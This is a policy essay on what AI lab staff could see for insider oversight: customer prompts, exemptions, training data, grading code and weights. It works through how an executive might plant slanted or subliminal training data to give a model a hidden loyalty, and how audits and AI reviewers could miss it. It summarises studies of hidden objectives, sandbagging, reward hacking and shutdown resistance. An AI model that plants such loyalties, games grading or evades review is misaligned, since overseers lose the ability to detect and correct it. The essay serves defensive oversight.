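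Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes a less dramatic event, a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the questions were outside its scope. Pathway argued that trying to get a secret doesn't count as taking it, and that OpenEvidence had never told the court, even under seal, what made its prompt special. It also argued that prompts aren't automatically secret, noting that Anthropic publishes its own system prompts.

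The court never ruled on the question. Doximity, which also sells AI tools to doctors, bought Pathway, and in October 2025 OpenEvidence dropped the case but kept the right to bring the claims again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to pursue them in a separate suit against Doximity. OpenEvidence and Doximity have now settled, according to Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*. OpenEvidence had already settled a third, similar suit against Veracity Health.

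A lab therefore has to assume that some of its customers' prompts are trade secrets, without knowing which ones. OpenEvidence's internal rule also gives a fair idea of what such customers expect. A company that hides its prompt from most of its own employees won't want a supplier's employees to read it.

The same Act protects whistleblowers who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who found evidence of a crime in a customer's prompt could therefore take it to a regulator, but not to colleagues or a journalist. Very few employees can see customers' prompts, however, so few could use this protection to report what is in them.

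### What the labs keep, and who can read it

A customer's software usually sends its instructions with every request, so the lab has a lasting copy only if it stores one. By default, OpenAI stores prompts and answers from its API for up to 30 days in logs for catching abuse. It may keep them longer if the law requires this or OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Some features, including the one for building agents, also store content until the customer deletes it.

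ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, summarizes OpenAI's privacy page for businesses as saying that only a narrow set of authorized employees can access customer content, and only for specific reasons. The reasons OpenAI has given are engineering support, investigating abuse and complying with the law. OpenAI also lets outside contractors, bound by confidentiality, review content for abuse. Its stated reasons don't include looking for misconduct by its own leaders, although an investigation of abuse could perhaps stretch to cover that.

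Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for conversations with the company's strongest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. Anthropic says that, by default, none of its personnel can read the stored conversations. If its software flags one as potentially harmful, a small set of approved reviewers can open it, and the system records each access in a log that they can't change or suppress. Google's rules for its Gemini API set a longer period in 2025, 55 days, and also let authorized employees review accounts that its software had flagged.

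Anthropic's log is useful for oversight as well as privacy. If it works as described, an executive who looked through a rival's conversations would leave a record. A lab could show all its staff how often reviewers opened customer data each month, and for what kinds of reasons, without revealing anything about the customers.

Many businesses want the lab to keep none of their data. Under zero data retention, the lab deletes prompts and answers once it has processed the request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that OpenAI staff can't review this content. OpenAI makes an exception for images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for people to check.

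Some records survive, including "system data", which OpenAI separates from customers' content. System data includes account details, usage statistics, billing information and support requests. OpenAI also keeps logs of administrative changes, such as who added a user or created an API key. An investigator could learn from these records that an account sent two million requests on a Sunday, who paid for them and who held the key, but not what the requests contained.

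Customers can supply a template that fixes the format of the model's answers. OpenAI counts this template as system data, and it could reveal more than the rest of that data. Fields called "voter name" and "strongest fear" would reveal a great deal to an investigator, though a careful customer would hide their purpose by labeling them A and B.

Sometimes a lab can't show its staff a customer's instructions because it never receives them. Amazon, for example, sells other companies' models through a service called Bedrock, and AWS's *Data retention* describes a mode in which Amazon's reviewers may read what customers send but the model's maker receives nothing.

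### What staff could see instead

A lab can give employees some information about its customers without revealing their instructions. The table lists the options from least to most revealing.

| What the lab shows | What it would catch | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts of customers by sector and purpose, to all staff | A sharp rise in a worrying kind of use, such as political persuasion | Anything that one customer does |
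| Summaries written by a model, to all staff | A kind of use that nobody had thought to count | Rare uses, which the privacy rules remove |
| A list of customers exempt from a usage rule, to all staff | An unfamiliar or oddly favored name | What the customer may now do |
| The text of each exemption, to all staff | Permission for something alarming | Misuse through an ordinary account |
| Customers' full instructions, to a small review group | A self-serving order | Anything that nobody stored, and accounts that the group never opens |

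Counts depend on honest labels, since a customer that picks "consulting" from a menu at signup will be counted under consulting whatever it does. A lab can instead have a model sort conversations by content, as in Clio, a system Anthropic described in December 2024.

In Clio, Claude first reads each conversation and notes a few features, such as the subject, while leaving out names and other private details. Software then groups similar conversations and drops any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations. Claude writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, and checks the results for anything that could identify a person. Employees can see and browse only the groups. In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations whose subjects the researchers already knew, Clio identified the right subject 94% of the time.

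The first Clio study covered a million conversations from Claude's consumer app. In 2025 Anthropic applied the same approach to business traffic for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude at work. Anthropic found that customers handed whole tasks to the model in 77% of business use, compared with about half of the use in the app. So a lab can summarize customers' traffic this way, at least where it stores the traffic long enough to analyze it.

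Clio has also caught abuse that nobody could see in single conversations, such as a network of accounts that each looked harmless alone but were producing spam to fool search engines. It can miss a lone account with an unusual purpose. If the software drops every group with fewer than 20 accounts, for example, an executive's private project that runs through one account won't appear in the summaries. A lab could send the dropped groups to a few reviewers instead of discarding them, but a group of one is hardly anonymous, so the customer's contract would have to allow it.

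OpenAI is testing a way to spot patterns of misuse in traffic that it can't read. Its system, Private Safety Processing, automatically analyzes related requests and gives the company only the category and severity of a problem. OpenAI's examples include people who repeatedly probe its safeguards and agents that keep going after a user tells them to stop. Software that looks for those things would probably not flag a customer quietly writing flattering material about OpenAI's chief executive.

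Exemptions are better for employees to look at than customers' prompts. A lab bans certain uses but sometimes relaxes a ban for one customer, for example to let a security company write attack code. The lab writes the exemption, so the customer has a much weaker claim to keep its text secret than it has for its own prompt. A lab can also describe exemptions publicly without revealing any customer's prompt. Anthropic did this in June 2024, when it announced that selected US government agencies could use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, and that its bans on such things as disinformation and weapons design still applied to them.

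A list of customer exemptions for staff could give each customer's name, the rule the lab relaxed, who requested the change, who approved it and when it expires. The list should also cover privileges that don't look like exemptions, such as access to Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to approved partners. It should include zero data retention too, because OpenAI must approve each customer that wants it, and approval makes the account much harder to investigate later.

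The list itself carries some risk. If a company has permission to test attacks on a particular model of insulin pump, readers can infer from the exemption that the pump may have a weakness. The lab can mask the name of the pump and leave the rest. Some customers will want their own names masked too, perhaps because they are preparing a merger. The lab could give each of them a fixed code name, so that employees can still notice when one unnamed customer receives five exemptions in a month.

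Only the review group would read prompts, and it would have to choose them carefully. Suppose a lab has 300,000 business customers and the group can review the prompts of 50 customers a week. Choosing at random, it would cover less than 1% of customers in a year, but if 200 customers have exemptions, it could read all of their prompts in a month. The group would also need a copy of the prompts and a contract that allows it to read them, and it would have neither for customers with zero data retention.

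### A hospital's clinical rules

Suppose a hospital uses a model to help nurses decide which callers need an ambulance. The prompt contains 60 clinical rules, some licensed from a medical publisher, along with the phone numbers of on-call doctors and the name of the records system. The hospital's software adds notes about the patient before each question.

Lab employees probably couldn't read customer content that includes patients' health data, even if the lab wanted them to. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) allowed health data covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, only on API accounts with zero data retention or a similar setting that keeps content out of its abuse logs. It has since added options under which it stores some content. One of these bars people from reading the content unless the law requires it, and another allows human review only of content that OpenAI's software flags.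 HIPAA also generally requires companies that handle patients' data to use and share no more than they need, which wouldn't allow the lab's salespeople to read it out of curiosity.

Very little would be lost by not showing a hospital's instructions to all of the lab's staff. The hospital might have told the model to steer callers away from a competitor, which would be serious misconduct, but the hospital's nurses and regulators are much better placed to discover it. An engineer at the lab couldn't judge whether a rule about potassium levels was medically sound or had been changed to save money.

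A lab can treat its own decisions differently from a customer's instructions. If it has relaxed a rule so that the model will discuss lethal doses with a hospital's clinicians, all staff could read that exemption and see who approved it. If the lab adds its own text to the hospital's conversations, as OpenAI says it may do on other companies' products, employees should be able to read that text separately from the hospital's.

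### A customer that an executive controls

Suppose an executive at the lab sets up a consulting firm in a friend's name and signs it up as a customer. The firm gets zero data retention and an exemption that gives it a model without the usual refusals. The executive uses the model to write thousands of training examples that favor the executive's interests, for an ally inside the lab to slip into the next model's training data. The lab's promise of confidentiality, which was meant to protect outside customers, now hides work that colleagues might otherwise have noticed.

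The firm would appear in the counts as one more consulting firm, and Clio's minimum group size would keep it out of the summaries. Most people wouldn't recognize its name on the list of exemptions. Employees would be most likely to notice a problem if they could read the text of the exemption, because somebody in sales or security may well ask why five consultants need a model that never refuses.

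The review group would find no prompts, and it might not get an automatic warning either. Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system for businesses in which software monitors for serious misuse while the customer can keep the data in its own cloud account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the alerts go directly to the customer, whose staff review them. That makes sense for a bank when an employee misuses the model, but at the consulting firm, the executive would receive the alerts about their own misuse.

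OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a specific customer to investigate or prevent severe harm, but it tells the customer in writing first. An honest company deserves that notice, but the executive would take it as a warning and stop. Investigators would do better to start with the records that survive, such as those showing who pays the bills, holds the API keys and approved the account.

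US-listed companies must disclose most dealings worth more than $120,000 in which an executive, a director or a close relative has a material interest. A lab's rule on related-party accounts would need a much lower threshold, or none, because at $10 per million tokens the consulting firm could produce 100,000 training examples of 500 tokens each for $500.

There is a strong case that a customer account controlled by one of the lab's executives should lose the usual confidentiality. Confidentiality protects customers from the lab, and an executive who is on both sides of the contract doesn't need protection from their own company. It also prevents colleagues from checking what the executive does with the account. But executives at AI labs often invest in other businesses. A start-up in which an executive owns 5% has other shareholders, employees and users, and their secrets shouldn't become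 less safe because an executive bought some of the shares. Patients at a medical clinic owned by an executive's spouse need the same protection.

So a rule based on control is better than one based on any financial tie. If an executive or a close relative controls a customer, the lab could refuse it zero data retention, require the board to approve any exemption, and let the review group read its prompts with patients' or clients' details removed. All staff would see that the account exists, who controls it, which model it uses and what for, but they wouldn't need to see its prompts. A business in which an executive holds only a small stake would appear on the same list but keep its confidentiality.

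Someone who secretly controls a business through a friend will try to keep their own name off the list. Delaware, where many US companies register, doesn't publish who owns them. A lab could require every customer that wants an exemption or zero data retention to name the people who control it, and ask each executive to sign a yearly statement of the businesses they control. A dishonest executive would lie, but the board could then act on the false statement.

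If the friend really owns the firm, the paperwork will look normal, but the way the firm became a customer may still be odd. Perhaps no salesperson ever spoke to the firm, or the approval took an hour when other customers wait a month, or the request came from the executive's office. The salespeople who handle ordinary requests would spot this quickly if the list records who asked for each exemption and how long the approval took.

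### Whether customers would leave

The obvious objection is commercial, and events in 2026 support it. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention in June, with the release of Claude Fable 5, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In an August risk report, it predicted that the requirement would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). About a week later, OpenAI announced that it intended to keep offering zero retention.

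Anthropic soon compromised, working with more than 100 customers on Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and offering eligible businesses zero retention until the new system was ready. The CX Today headline *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change, because 30-day retention was still the default for the strongest models in November. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, had found it hard to accept that even a few approved people might read flagged conversations. They told Anthropic that any human reviewer of their data had to be one of their own people. These companies seem very unlikely to let thousands of the lab's employees read their prompts.

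They might agree to much more limited disclosure. A new contract could let the lab tell its employees which models the customer uses, which rules the lab has relaxed for it, and whether anyone at the lab controls the customer. A bank with no ties to the lab's executives would give up almost nothing by accepting this, though customers that have something to explain would give up more. The lab is also in a strong position to insist on the clause when a customer wants an exemption, because the customer is asking for a favor that others don't get.

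A clause that allowed people to read prompts would need to be narrower. It could let a small independent group see a customer's instructions only if a related party was behind the account or there was specific evidence that someone at the lab was misusing the account. The customer could choose an outside law firm to read the instructions, which would meet part of the banks' objection. Such a clause wouldn't be entirely new, because businesses already accept some conditions on secrecy, including OpenAI's right to withdraw zero retention in severe cases.

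A lab can't rewrite thousands of existing contracts at once, but it could introduce the disclosure clause with its next strong model. Anthropic did this with its retention rules, which it attached to particular models while letting customers who were eligible for zero retention keep using older ones on their existing terms. Customers who buy through Amazon, Google or Microsoft would also need the clause in their agreements, because an executive's shell company could otherwise sign up there.

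A rival could still advertise that it tells its staff nothing about its customers. That would attract some customers if the clause covered their prompts, but probably few if it covered only exemptions and ownership. A lab could start by listing the companies its own executives control, because the executives can consent to this without any customer having to agree.

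## Fine-tuning data, grading rules and training code

An executive who secretly controls a customer account could use it to write thousands of slanted training examples, but they would affect the next model only if somebody added them to its training data. After that, the slant does not have to appear in any spec, system prompt or customer instruction. The written evidence is in the fine-tuning data and related code, which also contain much of what labs would least like rivals to read.

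### Six kinds of material

People at a lab may say "the training data" and mean any of six things.

| Material | What a reader learns about intended behavior | What a rival learns about method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example answers | The tone and content the lab wants | Little from a few, but a whole set could train the rival's own model |
| Preference comparisons (pairs of answers with a note of the better one) | Which faults the lab minds most | How the lab instructs the people or models that choose |
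| Grading rules | What earns a reward, often in plain English | Which qualities a machine can score reliably |
| Practice environments (simulated computers or workplaces with tasks to finish) | What the model may do to get a task done | Which tasks build ability and how to check success automatically |
| Code that generates data | What the lab asked another model to write | Most of the method, in a form that can make more data |
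| Mixture and order | What the lab emphasizes and what it added late | The recipe, on about a page |

Labs publish very little about their fine-tuning data, grading rules and training code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 says the model was trained on a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models, then substantially fine-tuned to fit the constitution. It also says that crowd workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior. Employees without further access know only what they can read about the data in the public card.

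Scoring code can also introduce a slant. Labs commonly use preference comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score. In the standard formula, if answers A and B score *a* and *b*, the chance that people prefer A is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*)). Two equally good answers have equal scores, so each has a 50% chance. If someone adds half a point to every answer that flatters the chief executive, the scores imply that people would pick a flattering answer over an equally good one 62% of the time, and training pushes the main model toward flattery. The slant appears only as one term in a line of scoring code, since nobody has written a flattering example.

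Labs also combine several scores into one. If someone raises the weight on user approval from 10% to 40% of the total, the model will change even though the text of every grading rule stays the same. A shift of this kind contributed to GPT-4o's flattery in 2025. To understand what a model learns to do, staff need to see the weight on each rule as well as its text.

The order of training also matters. A May 2026 entry on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes training models to understand the content of their spec before the rest of their alignment training. This changed and improved what the models learned from the later training. Two labs could therefore use identical examples and end up with different models, and a reader who saw every example but not the order would not know why.

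### Tone examples and training recipes

A rival that stole 5,000 examples of how to turn down a wedding invitation politely would gain little, because anyone can get similar answers by asking the finished model. A table of the proportions in which a lab mixes its practice tasks is much shorter but could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An engineer could memorize it, and RAND found that insights that small are the hardest to protect.

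If a lab treats all training data as one class, it will almost certainly hide all of it. It should instead divide both training data and grading rules by what each item would reveal to a rival. A rival would learn nothing from "Mark down answers that take sides in an election". But a rule that lets software judge whether a long mathematical argument is sound may have taken a team a year to get right, and seeing it could spare a rival that work.

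A lab can roughly test each line of grading text by asking whether a competent outsider could have written it after reading the published spec. If so, there is little reason to keep it from staff. Some lines will pass even though their value lies in the lab's discovery that they work, so someone from the research team should review borderline cases. That reviewer should have to give a reason for each line they withhold, and someone outside the team should be able to overrule them.

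A large set of good answers is worth stealing even if each one is dull, because a rival can train on the whole set. The lab could therefore let staff search the answers and read some of them, but not download them all. Stored examples also tend to include extra information, such as the instructions that produced them and the scores from several graders. A few hundred examples with this information might reveal the lab's methods, so the lab should remove it from the version that everyone sees.

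### What auditors find with and without the data

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had given a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes the model, whose goal was to do whatever it thought reward models would score highly. Training gave it 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, such as that recipes get higher scores for containing chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. Further training taught it to conceal these beliefs.

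Four teams tried to find a model's goal without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained the model. The three teams that could examine the weights and search the training data found the goal. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it.

This result is encouraging for access, but limited. The three successful teams had the weights as well as the data, so the comparison can't show how much the data alone contributed, and the one failure could have been bad luck. The data also contained documents that explicitly described the false beliefs, which someone secretly training a real loyalty into a model would try to avoid.

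Later experiments give a better idea of how hard it is to find hidden behaviors without the training data. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviors, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and not to confess them. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. It identified the behavior 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58% with the most useful extra tool, which had another model write varied passages for the suspect model to continue. None of the tools let it read the training data. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a current one would probably do better, but allowing ten guesses was generous.

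Human investigators have struggled too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. A second team, which didn't know how the models had been trained, spent up to 160 hours of work on the problem and misjudged four of the five. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models itself, it still misjudged three. Five models and one team are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that capable people can study a model for weeks and reach the wrong conclusion.

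Methods for finding hidden behaviors keep improving. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes how retraining a small part of a model, which requires access to the weights, can make a hidden behavior easier to spot. But when Lamerton and Roger tried both questioning and training data inspection on the same kind of model, inspecting the data revealed what questioning had missed.

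This evidence supports giving the data to someone who is looking for tampering. It is weaker support for giving them to 4,000 employees, most of whom will never run a search. The wider staff's advantage is that they know what is normal. If "consulting tone" examples appeared in the data, a salesperson would know that no customer had asked for them, which an auditor with excellent software might not know.

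### More examples than anyone can read

If a lab had five million fine-tuning examples of 500 words each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 83 working years to read them all. If the lab's 4,000 employees divided the examples equally, each could finish in about a week but would see only 1,250 of them, and nobody would see a pattern that ran across the whole set.

A small random sample will probably miss planted examples. If someone has planted 1,000 examples among the five million, a random sample of 1,000 has an 18% chance of containing at least one. To have a 95% chance, a reader must read about 15,000 examples, which would take three months full-time, and still has to recognize the planted one on sight.

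Software can read everything, but it makes mistakes. Say an AI reviewer catches 80% of the planted examples and wrongly flags one harmless example in a thousand. It will produce about 5,800 flags, 800 of them correct. One person could check them all in five weeks. The job gets much easier if the lab records who added each example, because the false alarms will be scattered across hundreds of contributors, while the planted examples will mostly come from one or two accounts.

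Models now write much of the fine-tuning data, so it's likely that no human has read most of the examples. A single page of instructions to a model can produce a million examples, and a slant that is hard to see in the examples may be obvious in the instructions. That page is probably the most valuable document in this class for oversight, but the code around it is among the most valuable to a rival. The lab could separate the two, much as it can separate a research agent's standing instructions from the description of the current experiment. Staff would read the instructions, while the filtering, scoring and mixing code stayed with the team that built it.

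### Data that look harmless

A person can sometimes read every example in a dataset and still miss the problem. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset about business skills and discovered after release that the data had made the model less honest. Anthropic left that part of the training out of Opus 4.8. As far as anyone has said, the effect was accidental, and the people who assembled the data had good reason to want it to work.

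Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested how well experts can foresee the side effects of training data. They showed machine-learning researchers small datasets that looked fairly ordinary and asked which of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or encouraging drunk driving, training on each dataset would produce. In 63% of cases, the researchers picked a behavior that the dataset did produce. Most of the datasets produced several, so random guessing would have scored 50%. A leading AI model scored 86%.

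Part of the AI's lead came from its tendency to answer "resisting shutdown" when in doubt, which happened to be right for two thirds of the datasets. On a stricter count, which accepted only the behavior that each dataset was built to produce, the AI still led with 57%, against 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for guessing. The datasets were also artificial, with about 150 examples each, and their effects were often modest. Even so, if specialists do this badly when they can read the dataset, an accountant browsing samples will not do better. A lab should have an AI predict the side effects of every dataset before training on it, and keep the prediction where staff can compare it with what happened.

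The researcher Owain Evans described a stranger case to Zershaaneh Qureshi of the 80,000 Hours Podcast in the summer of 2026. The training data listed personal preferences, such as a favorite soup and a favorite composer. Together they matched Adolf Hitler, and after training the model began identifying itself as him. Each preference was innocent on its own, so the data would certainly have passed an audit that judged one example at a time. Qureshi wrote in a summary of the episode that the data would have passed a very thorough safety audit.

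In subliminal learning, the training examples give a reader no clue to the trait that a model picks up from them. A "teacher" model with some trait writes data unrelated to it, and a "student" model trained on that data acquires the trait anyway. In the best-known demonstration, the teacher is instructed to love a particular animal and writes lists of numbers. The student sees only the numbers, and afterward it is more likely to name that animal as its favorite. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026, according to the reference list of *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026).

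A model can also pick up a preference for a politician from lists of numbers. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) compared two student models trained on number lists written by teacher models. The student trained on an ordinary teacher's lists named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers about politicians, while the student whose teacher had been told to favor him named him in about 78%. Reading the lists more closely wouldn't have revealed the preference. In the same paper, a simple classifier trained to tell an animal-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones did barely better than chance.

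Researchers disagree about how worried labs should be. One of the three models that van der Weijden and colleagues tried was almost unaffected. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of adjusting all the weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and it usually faded when they tested the student model under a different system prompt from the one used in training. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also describes the effect as brittle.

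Other researchers continue to find this effect. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in all eight new tasks tested and presents a method for detecting and preventing it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect appears most consistently when the teacher and student come from the same original model, although it can pass between different models if the data cover enough subjects.

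So the effect is real, but it currently looks like an unreliable way to secretly instill a loyalty in a large model. However, labs do train new models on the output of related models, which is the setup that most favors the effect, and nobody outside the labs knows how often a faint trait is passed on.

Even without settling the dispute, a lab could easily take the precaution of recording which model wrote each dataset and what instructions it had. In the experiment with politicians, the loyalty wasn't visible in the lists of numbers, but the teacher had an instruction in plain English to favor a named person. An employee with no technical training could catch the loyalty by reading that instruction. If a teacher had acquired its trait through earlier training, its instructions wouldn't mention the trait, so the record should also link each teacher to its own training data.

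### What could leak, and what contractors have already leaked

Besides training techniques, fine-tuning data contain material that is dangerous in itself. To teach a model not to help with a biological weapon, a lab needs examples of requests for help, and some of the rejected answers may contain real steps for making one. A practice environment for computer security may include attacks that work. Very few employees need to read this material, and those who do should be specialists. Other employees could see that a dataset exists, how large it is, who maintains it and which rule in the spec it serves.

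Fine-tuning data can also expose personal information. A user who clicked thumbs-down on an answer about their divorce didn't expect the lab's marketing department to read it. The data may also link crowd workers' names, pay rates and quality scores to what they wrote. Software can remove most of these details but will miss some, so search results drawn from real conversations should probably show counts and a paraphrase instead of the text.

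Labs have already shown parts of this class to thousands of people outside the company. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI, which hires people to write and rate training data, had kept project documents for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some were marked "confidential", and others contained contractors' personal details. Scale said it would investigate, and it disabled public sharing of its documents. In spring 2026, Wired reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor, another supplier, after a security breach there.

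The suppliers suffered most of the visible damage. Neither report showed a rival building a better model from the material, though such a gain would be hard to detect and a competitor would be unlikely to announce it. The leaks are a good reason to avoid careless file sharing but a weak reason to keep labeling instructions from a lab's own staff, who have signed longer contracts and have more to lose than a temporary hourly worker. It would be odd if a contractor could read the rules for a chatbot's answers about elections but the lab's own lawyers could not.

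A contractor usually sees the instructions for only one project, but an employee who can search the collection might see those for every project. The lab should therefore check what the instructions reveal together before it opens the collection to staff.

### Keeping test material away from the models

A lab deciding who can read a file now has to consider AI models as well as people. Employees ask AI agents to search company documents, fix code and summarize what they find, so the models can probably open any file that every employee can open.

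This matters most for tests and grading code. An agent that comes across the answer key can score well without the ability the test measures. A slower problem arises if the file ends up in a later model's training data. The chocolate-loving model in the Marks experiment learned from documents what graders supposedly liked, and then acted on some of those beliefs even though training had never rewarded it for doing so. Sheshadri and colleagues gave half of their models hidden behaviors by training them on 40,000 invented documents that only described the behavior. A few stray memos would have a much smaller effect, but a lab that trains on its internal archive could include a great many.

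In its system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that the model tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded, though this appeared to have only modest effects on its behavior. The card also includes blocklists for two tests of research ability, presumably to stop the model from looking up the answers online. A lab also needs to stop its models from looking up answers in its own files.

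The simplest fix is to give people and their AI assistants separate permissions. An employee could open a grading rule in a viewer that no agent can reach, and the lab could put a unique string of characters in each sensitive file so that its training software can find and discard any copies. Employees will get around this by pasting text into a chatbot, usually to get a summary. The viewer should warn them against this, and the chatbot should refuse files that contain the string.

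Labs should keep the questions and answers in a hidden test from models and most staff. Staff can judge whether the lab is testing for the right things from a description of what each test covers, who wrote it and when it last ran. Grading rules for everyday conduct can be shared more widely, because the lab is happy for a model to learn that it will lose points for flattery.

### What staff could see in place of the full data

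The first substitute is a search tool that lets an employee type the name of an executive, a party or a company and see a count of matching examples, the datasets they come from and a few short excerpts. Limits on the number of results would make it slow to copy a dataset piece by piece. Managers should not be able to see an employee's searches, because looking up the chief executive's name, even 12 times in a week, is a proper use of the tool. The security team would still need to see unusually heavy use, so employees would have to trust that team.

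Each dataset could also have a half-page summary of its purpose, the passage of the spec it serves, its approximate size, the model or people who wrote the data, and any side effects the lab predicted or found. Because a dishonest contributor could write a dishonest summary, an AI tool should draft it from the data. A contributor who wanted to call 3,000 flattering examples "consulting, general" would then have to override the draft and leave a record.

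A log of changes is probably more useful, though less interesting to read. For every dataset, grading rule and scoring weight, it would show who requested, made and approved each change, and which training runs used it. The log can hide the values of the weights. Staff would see that the weight on "user approval" went up on March 3 at the product team's request, but not that it went from 0.1 to 0.4. This reveals little about the lab's methods unless an entry gives away the purpose of an unannounced technique, and the log can use code names for such techniques.

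An employee could use these to check the executive's planted examples. The search tool would find 400 that mention the executive's other company. The log would show that an ally added the batch at 11 p.m. the night before a training run, without a request from any team. The draft summary would describe the content as favorable commentary on one business. Each of these could have an innocent explanation, but an employee who noticed all three would have much stronger evidence to take to the board than a feeling that the model favored the executive.

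If the ally had used subliminal data instead, neither the search nor the summary would reveal it. Only the log would help, because it would show that an unfamiliar model wrote a large batch of numbers for no stated reason.

### Anthropic's attempt at AI review

Anthropic has gone further than most labs in saying it wants AI to check all of this. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets out a plan to keep central logs of every critical activity in AI development. AI would analyze the logs for security threats, worrying behavior by insiders (both people and AI systems), and training processes or data that are inconsistent with Claude's public constitution.

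Anthropic started with a representative sample of its fine-tuning data and rewards, which it reviewed for flagrant conflicts with the constitution. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the review found nothing that existing checks weren't already catching, so the company stopped running it routinely. A later review of another sample also flagged nothing. On October 19, 2026, Anthropic retired the broader goal that included the review and said it was reconsidering which alignment goals work best.

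The larger plan is still unfinished. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a target of January 1, 2027 for moving toward an "eyes on everything" state, with comprehensive records and AI to analyze them.

The most likely explanation for the review finding nothing is that the data was clean. But the review looked for egregious problems that Claude could detect, and the dataset that made Opus 4.7 less honest suggests that the damaging problems may not look egregious. The 1,000 planted examples also showed that sampling is a poor way to find something rare and deliberate. Dropping the review because it duplicated other checks makes sense if the worry is accidental drift from the constitution, but less so if the worry is an insider who knows how the other checks work.

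A lab could make the result more informative by planting harmless decoys. Someone outside the training team would slip 50 examples that favor an invented politician into the data, let the reviewer look for them, and remove them before training. A report of "nothing found" would be good evidence if the reviewer had caught 45 of the decoys, but everyone would know to ignore it if the reviewer had caught only four. Researchers at Anthropic already do something similar with AI monitors. Their SLEIGHT-Bench, which Anthropic lists among its May 2026 work, collects transcripts that exploit the monitors' blind spots.

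The reviewing model could be disloyal too. If an executive has planted a loyalty in one model and the lab uses that model to inspect the next one's training data, it may pass over the very examples the lab needs to find. Anthropic acknowledges a version of this problem in its policy, where it warns that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, the evidence may be suspect because AI systems could have manipulated it. Adding a reviewer from another developer would help, but the lab would have to run it on its own machines or trust a competitor with the data. An older model from before the executive's time would be easier to use but will miss more.

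Someone still has to receive the flags, and if only the head of training does, the executive could suppress them with that person's help. The lab could also send every flag that involves a senior person to the board, and show all staff a monthly count of the records reviewed, the flags raised and closed, and the decoys caught. Anthropic already gives all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust the full version of its roadmap, including the sensitive intellectual property and details of its defenses that it removes from the public version. A monthly count would reveal far less than that document does, but an employee who saw that 40 flags were raised in October and 39 closed could still ask about the remaining one.

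## Model weights

An employee worried about tampering would learn nothing about a model's behavior by reading its weights, even though training data affects the model only through them. If a model had a trillion weights, reading one per second without a break would take about 32,000 years. A planted loyalty would probably depend on a great many numbers that also help the model with grammar and arithmetic, and no label would mark them.

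A thief can run the model on a computer without understanding the numbers, so weights would do the most harm of the five kinds of information if they leaked. They are also the least informative to an ordinary reader, which makes them the easiest kind to decide about. Hardly anyone should have a copy, but deciding what everyone else should get instead takes more thought.

### What a thief gets

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the expense of training, which someone who steals only the training recipe would still have to pay. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of calculations that use the weights) and enough computing power to run the model. RAND thinks a thief might infer the architecture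 from the weights file, and it put the cost of running the model in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

The thief also escapes the lab's safeguards. Some are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and they don't come with the file. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, the two have identical weights, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5's too. Other safeguards are in the weights, because the lab trained the model to refuse certain requests. A thief can undo that by training the model further on examples in which it complies, which takes far less computing power than the original training.

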